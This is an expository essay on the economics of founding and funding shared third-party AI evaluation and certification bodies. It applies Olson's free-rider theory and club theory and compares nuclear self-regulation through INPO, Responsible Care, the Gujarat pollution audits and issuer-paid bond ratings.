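# Who would found and fund shared third-party AI evaluation and certification bodies, and why

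## Why a shared evaluator is hard to pay for

A shared evaluation body tests, audits or certifies the AI systems of several developers, and no single developer owns it. It is not obvious who would set up such a body and keep paying for it, because much of what it produces is just as useful to people who paid nothing.

Suppose an evaluator develops a test of whether a chatbot would give real help to someone attacking a city's water supply, runs it on five companies' models and publishes the findings. The water utility, its insurer and the national government all learn something, and the five companies learn which kinds of safeguard fail. A company that paid nothing can read the same report as one that paid for all of it. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Companies can do this without bad faith if each expects the report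 to come out anyway.

### Checking, certifying, founding and funding

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An audit is a broader check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines auditing as third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors it describes would interview staff, read governance records and examine models that a company uses only internally. By contrast, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

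Certification is a third party's formal statement that a system or company meets a stated standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes it as written assurance from an independent body, and adds that ISO itself writes standards but leaves certification to other organisations. Accreditation is official approval of an auditor or certifier as competent to do the work, and ISO/IEC (2020) applies the term to the bodies that do the assessing. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and also an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, and certification, accreditation and this oversight each need a budget.

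The founder of a body sets it up and writes its first rules, while the funder pays its running costs. These can be different parties, and neither has to be the party under inspection. For example, a conservation charity and Unilever, a very large buyer of frozen fish, sponsored the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries.

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ordinary firms, such as business users, suppliers and insurers, depend on those models or carry some of their risk. Either group can fund an evaluator in several ways. In an auditee-pays arrangement, the company under inspection chooses and pays its evaluator, which creates an incentive problem serious enough that Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. With a pooled fund, several companies pay in and someone other than the company under evaluation pays the evaluators.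 Developers can also give in-kind support, meaning free use of models, computing or staff time. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses or approves to check developers against public safety goals.

### What the body makes and who can be shut out

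Whether anyone will pay for a shared evaluator depends on whether it can withhold what it produces from those who don't pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Members can also use a club good without leaving less for each other, but the club can exclude non-members. A selective benefit is any advantage that goes only to those who join or pay. An evaluator produces all three.

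| What the evaluator makes | Can it shut out a developer that does not pay? |
|---|---|
| Test methods | No, once it publishes them. It can still keep the live questions secret. |
| Knowledge of general risks | No, once it publishes. Withholding a serious danger from non-payers would defeat the purpose. |
| Public trust in the industry | No. Customers and politicians who trust "AI" more will trust the free rider's AI more too. |
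| Results on a developer's own model | Yes. It can give the detailed results to that developer alone, or decline to test the model. |
| A certificate | Yes. Only those that meet the standard and pay may display it. |
| Early access to tests | Yes, though selling it can damage the tests. |

The top half of the table lists most of the public's reasons for wanting such a body, and the bottom half lists what the body can sell. Trust in the industry is an awkward case because developers want it for commercial reasons but can't buy it individually. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, describes the same difficulty in chemicals, where a pollution accident at one firm can damage the reputation of all the others. The American trade association responded by making its safety programme, Responsible Care, compulsory for members. American nuclear operators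 set up a joint institute for a similar reason after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the classic treatment of this problem, the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to common belief. Every member would be better off if the group got what it wanted, but each would rather that the others paid for it. Olson assumed for the sake of argument that everyone agreed perfectly on the goal and on how to reach it, so disagreement could not explain the failure to act.

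Suppose a shared good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member gains by buying the good alone only if F × V is greater than C. A good can therefore be worth far more to the group than it costs, even though no single member would gain by buying it alone.

Suppose five developers are each asked to contribute $10m to a shared evaluator, and each $10m of evaluation gives every developer $4m of benefit, say through better safeguards and calmer regulators. Each contribution then creates $20m of benefit across the five, but the developer that pays gets only $4m of it and is $6m worse off than if it had kept the money. If all five pay, each gets $20m of benefit and comes out $10m ahead. The table shows one developer's net gain, in millions of dollars, depending on how many of the others pay. The last column adds a certificate, worth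 $7m to its holder, that only payers receive.

| Others that pay | It refuses | It pays | It pays and gets the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 17 |

Without the certificate, refusing beats paying by $6m in every row, so all five refuse. Each ends with nothing, when it could have had $10m if all had paid.

Olson expected this failure in large groups, where nobody notices whether one more member pays, but he allowed for exceptions that matter a good deal for an industry with only a handful of leading companies. In a group of about five, members do notice. If one stops paying, costs visibly rise for the rest, who may stop too, and a member thinking of quitting can foresee this. Olson called such a group "intermediate" and held that theory alone could not settle what it would do.

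In the invented case, suppose exactly three of the five developers pay, and each knows that the other two will quit if it does. Each payer nets $2m by staying and nothing by leaving, so the arrangement can hold. But the two developers that don't pay net $12m each. All five would rather be in that position, and they may haggle over who pays and never set up an evaluator. Requiring unanimous pledges doesn't solve this either, since any one developer could then hold out for a better deal.

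A member with much more at stake than the rest may pay for the evaluation alone. Suppose the largest developer sells to so many banks and hospitals that $10m of evaluation is worth $12m to it. It will pay the whole bill and gain $2m, while the other four get their $4m each without paying. Olson called this "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it helped to explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The large developer will also stop paying too early. Later rounds of testing usually find less, and once another $10m round is worth only $9m to the large developer, it will buy no more. That round might still be worth $3m to each of the other four, and so $21m to the group, but it would go unfunded because no single member would spend the $10m.

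According to Potoski and Prakash, the firms with the most to lose from a bad shared reputation took the lead in Responsible Care and in the American forestry industry's programme.

### What makes a developer pay

For groups with no such dominant member, Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, which rewards those who contribute or punishes those who do not. In many cases, the organisation sells its members something they want for themselves and spends the surplus on the common aim. According to Econlib, Olson called this the "by-product theory". An evaluator could likewise sell private test results and use the profit for public research.

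A developer will pay when its own share of the extra public benefit, plus the selective benefit, is greater than the fee. In the invented case, that share is $4m and the fee is $10m, so the certificate must be worth more than $6m to its holder. At $7m, paying beats refusing by $1m in every row of the table, so no developer needs to trust any other. A penalty would have the same effect if developers that refused to pay lost a legal protection worth $7m to them.

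A developer's incentive to pay depends on the extra benefit its own payment would add, not on the total benefit of having an evaluator. An executive can believe that independent testing is worth hundreds of millions to the company and still decline to contribute, because the testing will happen or fail to happen whatever the company does. So public statements of support for third-party evaluation are weak evidence of willingness to pay for it.

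Olson's own definition was stricter. He required the selective incentive to be worth more than the member's whole share of the cost, which would be $10m here. That makes sense for the very large groups he mostly had in mind, where members wouldn't notice any benefit from their own contributions. Among five developers, the $4m benefit is noticeable, so the certificate can be worth less than $10m and still be enough.

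### Clubs and what a certificate is worth

The $7m was an assumption. The theory of clubs, which began with the economist James Buchanan, can help answer whether a real certificate could be worth that much. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) is about goods that lie between the purely private and the purely public, such as a swimming pool. A pool costs more than it is worth to any single swimmer, so one person would not buy it alone. Each additional member lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded, and the club is at its best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss from crowding. A perfectly public good has no such point. Newcomers take nothing away and might contribute something, so a club of any finite size is too small.

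Marciano (2021) recounts in *James Buchanan* that Buchanan was also less pessimistic about voluntary cooperation than most economists of his day. He accepted that people in large groups free ride, but argued that people in small groups adjust to what others do and to what they expect others to do, and sometimes even follow the rule they would like everyone to follow. This gives some reason to hope that five developers could cooperate, but it doesn't explain how they would pay an evaluator's staff.

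A swimming club can charge for its pool because it can keep non-members out. Anyone can use published safety research, so a shared evaluator has to sell something else that it can restrict to members. Potoski and Prakash built their account of voluntary environmental programmes on this idea. A firm that joins such a programme agrees to pollute less than the law allows. The cleaner air is a public good that the firm can't charge for, but in return the firm can use the programme's name, and customers, lenders and regulators who care about pollution can favour it over firms without the name. The name is a club good, because only members may use it and one member's use leaves just as much for the others. Buchanan's clubs exist to supply the club good itself, whereas these programmes use it to reward firms for supplying a public good. Members also usually spend more on meeting the standard than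 on the fee. A fair version of the payment condition for AI would therefore add whatever a developer spends on passing to the $10m.

Potoski and Prakash list four points at which such a programme can fail: nobody may found it, firms may not find it worth joining, members may quietly ignore the rules, and the outsiders who were supposed to reward good behaviour may not bother. The last point looks especially fragile for AI certification, because the certificate's value depends on people who have no say in the programme. If hospitals, insurers and government buyers treat certified and uncertified models alike, the certificate is worth nothing to its holder, however good the testing.

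Some evidence suggests that outsiders respond to membership and that members change their conduct. Potoski and Prakash cite Innes and Sam's study of 33/50, a pollution programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Although the agency had promised participants no special treatment, inspection rates fell by 6.6% for firms that joined and rose by 8% for firms that did not. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an analysis of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with government regulations. Both results concern existing programmes with a known name or a regulator behind them, so they provide little evidence about a new certificate that no buyer has heard of.

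A certificate's worth also depends on how strict it is and on who else holds it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in the Environmental Protection Agency's programmes between attracting members and upholding standards. A strict standard impresses outsiders but puts off applicants. More members make a label better known, up to a point, but a label that every company has no longer identifies the careful ones. Suppose the AI certificate is worth $9m to a sole holder, and $1m less to each holder for every further developer that gets it. At a price of $6m, three developers will buy it, a fourth will be indifferent and a fifth will stay out. But the certificate could instead become more valuable as it spreads, if being the only uncertified developer embarrassed a company and lost it customers. How customers react therefore determines whether the evaluator certifies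 the whole industry or only the companies that least need watching.

Who founds the body affects these choices. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, a formal model that shares its title with the later review, compare programmes sponsored by governments, trade associations and environmental groups. They assume that an industry sponsor looks after members' profits, that environmentalists look after the public benefit, and that a government weighs all interests but usually can't turn applicants away. If the programme can monitor its members perfectly, such a government may do better to leave sponsorship to industry when the public benefit is small enough, and to environmentalists when it is large enough. Applied to AI, this favours a founder that cares about outsiders when testing is mainly meant to protect people who never bought the product. However, the firms in the model are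 all identical, unlike frontier developers.

### The bill that comes before the first certificate

The discussion so far has assumed that the body already exists. But a certificate has no value when it is first proposed. Before a developer can hold one, somebody has to hire testers, write the standard, agree terms for access to confidential models and persuade buyers to take notice. Olson expected such setup costs to make the first unit of any shared good disproportionately expensive. He included the costs of communication and bargaining among members and of creating and staffing an organisation, and noted that a group has to buy some minimum amount of organisation.

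Free riding therefore returns earlier, when the evaluator is being founded. Once the evaluator exists, it will want as many paying members as it can get, so it will sell certificates to latecomers too. A developer loses nothing by letting others pay the founding cost and buying the same certificate later.

The founder could try to recover its money through fees, and in van 't Veld and Kotchen's model each member's fee includes a share of the fixed cost of establishing the standard. But someone must still advance the money and risk losing it, and there may be little room to raise fees. Suppose the $10m in the invented case is a yearly fee and founding the evaluator costs $15m. Recovering that sum from five members over three years adds $1m a year to each member's fee, raising it to $11m. That equals the $4m of public benefit plus the $7m value of the certificate, so the developers no longer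 have any reason to prefer paying.

Olson's theory allows a few ways to fund a shared evaluator. One very large beneficiary may gain enough to justify paying the whole cost. An organisation that exists for another purpose, such as a trade association, has already met the cost of organising its members. A government can compel payment. The theory fits donors badly. Olson himself thought it could be stretched to cover philanthropy but was not particularly useful there.

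Potoski and Prakash describe some of the reasons organisations found voluntary programmes even though they don't need the certificate themselves. Trade associations do it to protect their industry's reputation and to head off regulation. Campaigning groups do it when the law falls short of what they want, and perhaps also to stand out among rivals for the same donors. For governments, a voluntary programme can be cheaper and less adversarial than writing and enforcing rules.

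### Benchmarks as a public good that wears out

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes a closely related argument about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare AI models. The paper models a score as the system's true quality plus any systematic bias and random noise, and the noise shrinks as the benchmark's validity rises. Maintaining validity takes continual spending, because a question helps to separate the best models only while its difficulty is close to what those models can do. As models improve, someone has to write harder questions.

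The producer who pays for a benchmark collects only part of its value, because researchers, regulators and business customers use the scores too. Esposito and Zhang call the producer's share the "appropriability parameter", α, which lies between 0 and 1. Society would do best to keep spending until the last dollar adds just a dollar of total value. A private producer stops when α times that added value has fallen to a dollar. Because α is less than 1, this happens sooner, and the benchmark is worse than it should be. Olson derived nearly the same condition for a member of a group, with the member's fraction F in place of α.

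The result is deduced from a model, and nobody has measured α, so it gives the direction of the shortfall but not its size, which could be almost anything. If, for illustration, the social value of a benchmark were 20 times the square root of the amount spent on it, with both in millions of dollars, the best level of spending would be $100m. A producer that captured half the value would spend $25m, and one that captured a fifth would spend $4m. Esposito and Zhang also present data on more than 1,000 credentialed professionals who do evaluation and training work through a hiring platform. The pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points above the premium for the easiest. This supports their claim that good test questions are expensive to write, but it doesn't show how much of a benchmark's value its producer can capture.

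Esposito and Zhang call a benchmark non-rival, meaning that one group's use of it does not prevent another's, but this is much truer of reading the scores than of using the questions. A developer that trains on the questions makes the test less useful for everyone. Esposito and Zhang account for this in their equations by multiplying each question's power to separate models by (1 − z), where z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become something developers can prepare for. The question loses half its power when z is one half and all of it when z is 1.

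Selling early access to tests is risky. Early access is an attractive selective benefit because a developer who sees the questions before launch can fix weaknesses in time. But the developer can also train the model to pass those particular questions without fixing the underlying weakness, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it did. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing the procedures, including the evaluators' credentials and the checks for leaks. An evaluator that followed this advice could still sell an early appointment, or a private report on what went wrong, without revealing the questions. Its certificate would still be meaningful, but the evaluator would have less to offer the developers it wants as members.

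Influence over the test's design is another private advantage, possibly the most tempting one for a founder. Esposito and Zhang extend their model to a company that can work to shift a benchmark towards what its own systems do well. The more that regulation and sales depend on scores, the more the company gains from doing so. It can argue for including some subjects and leaving out others, or for retiring a question at a convenient moment, all without falsifying anything. A developer that founds the evaluator and writes its first rules is well placed to do this, which is a reason for it to pay the founding cost and for everyone else to doubt the results.

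## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Every American utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a shared inspection body, and helps pay for it. NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts the accident that led to INPO's creation, which began on 28 March 1979 at a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. By December the utilities had founded INPO as a non-profit company near Atlanta.

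INPO's *Our history* presents the founding as a response to the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident. But when INPO's founders briefed the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in March 1980, William Lee, president of Duke Power and chairman of INPO, said that utility executives had seen the need for such a body in April and May 1979, months before the Kemeny Commission reported. Until then, he said, the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". The transcript of the briefing is the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980).

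### What the utilities paid

INPO started with a budget of $11m for 1980. It charged each utility one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor, at about $39,000 a point. A utility with two reactors on one site therefore owed about $117,000. A reactor's size did not affect the fee unless the reactor was very small. By the day of the briefing, 54 of about 64 eligible utilities had paid and none had refused.

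Olson expected large members to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, but this formula slightly favored them. A utility with a single reactor owed $97,500, while one with six reactors on three sites owed about $45,500 per reactor.

INPO had 64 members, a lot for a voluntary scheme, and would have existed without any one utility's dues. But the dues were tiny compared with the losses at stake. The founders were also planning insurance that would pay a utility $2m a week for replacement electricity after a long shutdown, and dues of $117,000 equaled about ten hours of those payments. Carter had asked the state agencies that set electricity prices to let utilities recover safety spending promptly, so customers might end up bearing much of the cost. Utilities also benefited from lending INPO experienced operators, because INPO reimbursed their pay and the operators returned after a year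 or two of seeing how other plants worked.

The arrangement has lasted. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists a budget of $81.6m, funded mostly by dues that still depend on sites and reactors. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to an interview with one of its executives (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

### How an inspection becomes pressure

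The case for joining INPO is that utilities share a reputation, so a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, refers to this shared risk in its title and treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. INPO still recruits on this basis, and its *Member Services* describes an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many".

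This gives careful operators a reason to want careless ones inspected, but it gives the careless ones much less reason to change, so INPO needs some way to pressure them to improve.

The pressure starts with an inspection. In 1980 INPO planned to send teams of about six people to a plant for one or two weeks to examine its management, training, maintenance and emergency planning. The teams would compare the plant with "benchmarks of excellence", the best performance found at any plant, which INPO intended to be stricter than the legal minimum. The utility now receives a written report and a numerical rating. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), NRC chair Ho Nieh says INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

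Much of the pressure to improve comes from other utilities. Their chief executives fill most of INPO's board, and in 2006 the utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on inspection teams. Formally, INPO shares a plant's detailed results only with its owner, but a poor performer still has to answer to people who know the business. If the company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors. The last step is suspension, which INPO had never used as of 2007.

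Suspension from INPO would make insurance harder to get. The utilities set up their own mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), at about the same time as INPO. Members of a mutual can face extra charges after another member's accident, so one executive told the NRC in 1980 that he would "want to be sure that my colleagues are just as good as I am". The founders had meant to require INPO membership for cover from the start, but put it off because their lawyers worried about antitrust law. By 2007 the utilities NEIL insured had authorised it to read their INPO evaluations for anything that might affect their insurability. Camacho reports that insurers also use INPO's practices in setting premiums. A utility would struggle to find another insurer, since NEIL writes essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency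 AM Best in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

The NRC is a backstop to the insurer because it can order a plant to shut down. The NRC also relies on INPO's accreditation of training programmes under a federal rule, so this part of INPO's work has legal force. An accrediting board picks five members for each decision, and at least three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

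### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of this system is Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company operated. The company's president, Austin (1988), wrote to the NRC and enclosed a twelve-page account by INPO's president, Zack Pate, of three years spent trying to change the station.

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the station a 5, the lowest rating. Pate found the managers defensive, wrote to the chief executive and met both executives privately. In late 1986 the rating improved to 4.

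On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after reports that control-room operators were sleeping on shift. INPO had not discovered this. General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional, told the NRC after raising the problem with the company's managers without result. More than two years of private warnings had failed to prevent the breakdown, which the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blames on managers at the plant and in the head office as well as on the operators.

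INPO pushed harder after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry, who told the company that its senior managers were refusing to accept responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked the executives that September. INPO inspected the station again the same month and again rated it 5. The company then resisted showing INPO its internal interviews. When INPO did read them, it found accounts of rubber-band fights and of an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

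In January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of a company board committee, calling the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company had disciplined operators and plant managers, but apparently nobody at head office, where Pate thought the fault lay. He asked for the letter to go to every director, with copies to the station's co-owners, to the NRC and to NEIL. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

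By then the reactors had been idle for ten months, so it is hard to tell how much of this was INPO's doing. The letter blamed senior managers and went to people who could replace them, but the regulator had to stop the reactors. The company had agreed in 1984 to let the insurer, NEIL, see its evaluations, yet Pate's chronology lists no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

### Responsible Care, without inspectors

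The chemical industry had a similar reputation problem and built a much weaker body. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have appeared only in industries that the public or the government distrusts.

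The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no one for falling short.

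*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted the plants' reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals by how small a spill of each the law treats as an emergency, so a pound of a substance with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

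Firms whose plants polluted more than was typical for their type were more likely to belong. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to belong, which matches what Potoski and Prakash reported. In the main models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half, but the faster decline after 1990 came from non-members, while members continued to improve at about their earlier pace.

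When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies mainly on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The data therefore give fairly good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, but weaker reason to think it slowed improvement.

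King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, but INPO had never suspended a member either. INPO differed in that it sent inspectors, and an insurer and a regulator could act on what they found. King and Lenox also cite Rees's observations that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much inspection achieves by itself.

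### How far frontier developers resemble the utilities

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the nuclear comparison to AI and warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer, but the company did not fund the research.

There are even fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities, which by Olson's reasoning should make cooperation easier. But newcomers can cause accidents too, and INPO is struggling to recruit them. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and an adviser to one, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen INPO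 improve a plant's reliability and tend to regard it as more red tape. They may also be wary of the big utilities, which Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues control it and are not inclined to welcome competitors. A body founded by today's leading AI developers would invite the same suspicion.

Probably only some AI failures would hurt the whole industry's reputation. If one company's chatbot gives its customers bad legal advice, they can switch to a rival, which gains from the mistake. If a model helps someone carry out a mass poisoning, voters may well want limits on every developer. Trout makes the related argument that markets already punish many failures that hurt a product's own buyers but do much less about catastrophes that fall on others. Developers therefore have the strongest common interest in testing for catastrophic risks. But chemical companies also shared a reputation, and it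 was enough to get Responsible Care founded but not to make its members improve faster.

The premise about competition mostly fails for AI developers. Electric utilities in 1979 had little to lose by showing each other how they ran their plants, and INPO's first president expected them to copy each other's good ideas openly. Trout describes frontier developers as being in an "existential race" for market share, which draws investment away from safety. They would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model, as INPO's borrowed inspectors examine plants. Reactor start-ups already worry about revealing their designs this way, and INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them. AI developers also have no state agency that lets them add safety costs to a regulated price. Competition need not destroy such a body once it exists, since INPO's members kept sharing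 safety information after deregulation made some of them rivals. But they had already been sharing it for years, while AI developers would have to start as rivals.

Nuclear operators also knew what they were trying to prevent, and could measure some of their progress. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2007 most plants had no such shutdowns and median output was above 91%, according to INPO. How much of this INPO caused is uncertain, because every operator had joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC was also imposing many new requirements, and Lee complained of one plan estimated at 13,000 staff-years. Safety also saved operators some money, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. In AI the hazards are newer, and tests become less useful as models improve.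 INPO could take the best plant as its standard, but even the most careful AI developer may be unprepared for a danger that no developer has faced. A failed safety test is also more likely to delay an AI product than to increase its uptime.

The most important difference may be that American AI developers need no federal operating licence for their models, so no agency has the power over them that the NRC used at Peach Bottom. Some proposals would create a self-regulator for AI by statute. Trout would start with a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL, that covered a few major developers against catastrophic risks. But Trout doesn't expect developers to form one on their own, so he recommends that the law require them to carry this insurance.

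## What happens when the inspected company chooses and pays

An American nuclear utility can't choose its inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and its dues don't depend on the rating it receives. In most private auditing, the audited company pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the report. The best evidence on how far auditors give in to this pressure comes from studies of factory pollution audits and corporate bond ratings.

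### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Many had to hire a private auditor, who was required to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

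*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator. The test covered all 473 factories that had to hire a private auditor in two industrial regions. About half kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

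Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% of the factories exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

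The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of this reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

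Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show what a central pool would achieve by itself. Duflo and colleagues thought each part depended on the others. If a pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could keep looking for lenient ones. If nobody repeated the measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent numbers. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus's effect. But every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

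The researchers raised the money in the pool themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether factories would have paid into one. The regulator adopted much of the design. It approved random allocation and a predetermined fee in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations that supported the study. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will still need pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

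### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging the investors who used its ratings. S&P switched to charging issuers in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this switch to test whether ratings depend on who pays. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so a general change in companies' finances should have affected both agencies' ratings without changing the gap between them.

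S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which Jiang and colleagues estimate was enough to lower an issuer's interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point and save it about $51,000 a year. S&P became more generous only with bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were influencing its judgement.

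A more generous rating can also be more accurate, because an issuer that pays an agency may give it more information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same changes in business model and found that agencies became better and faster at predicting defaults once issuers paid, relative to agencies that charged investors. Both findings could be true if the switch brought S&P better information along with more pressure to please issuers. Jiang and colleagues could only compare S&P's ratings with another agency's, whereas the researchers in Gujarat measured the pollution again. The Jiang study is therefore good evidence that payment changes ratings, but much weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

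A rating agency's owners, as well as its customers, can affect its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders that together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which those two had important investments. A shared AI evaluator whose founding developers kept seats on its board could similarly favour those developers, even if they stopped paying for it.

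### How little a certifier may choose to reveal

A certifier can leave buyers poorly informed without falsifying anything. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

Suppose three companies sell chatbots worth $2m, $6m and $10m to buyers, who can't tell them apart. The only certifier sets a pass mark so low that all three pass, and it publishes only whether each one passed. Buyers assume any chatbot without a certificate is the worst one, so they pay $2m for an uncertified chatbot and $6m, the average, for a certified one. The certificate is therefore worth $4m to each seller, and the certifier can collect almost $12m of the $18m buyers spend.

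If the certifier published exact values instead, the weakest seller would gain nothing from a certificate and wouldn't buy one. The other two would each pay up to $4m, so the certifier would collect at most $8m from a single fee, which is less than it earns by giving buyers less information.

A competitor could upset this arrangement by charging, say, $3m to publish exact values. The best seller would then keep $7m instead of about $2m, and once it left, the old certificate would be worth less to the remaining sellers. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

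Labels for consumer products show a similar pattern. *Coarse Grades*, a study of certifiers that withhold information, reports that certifiers that issue pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the actual figure.

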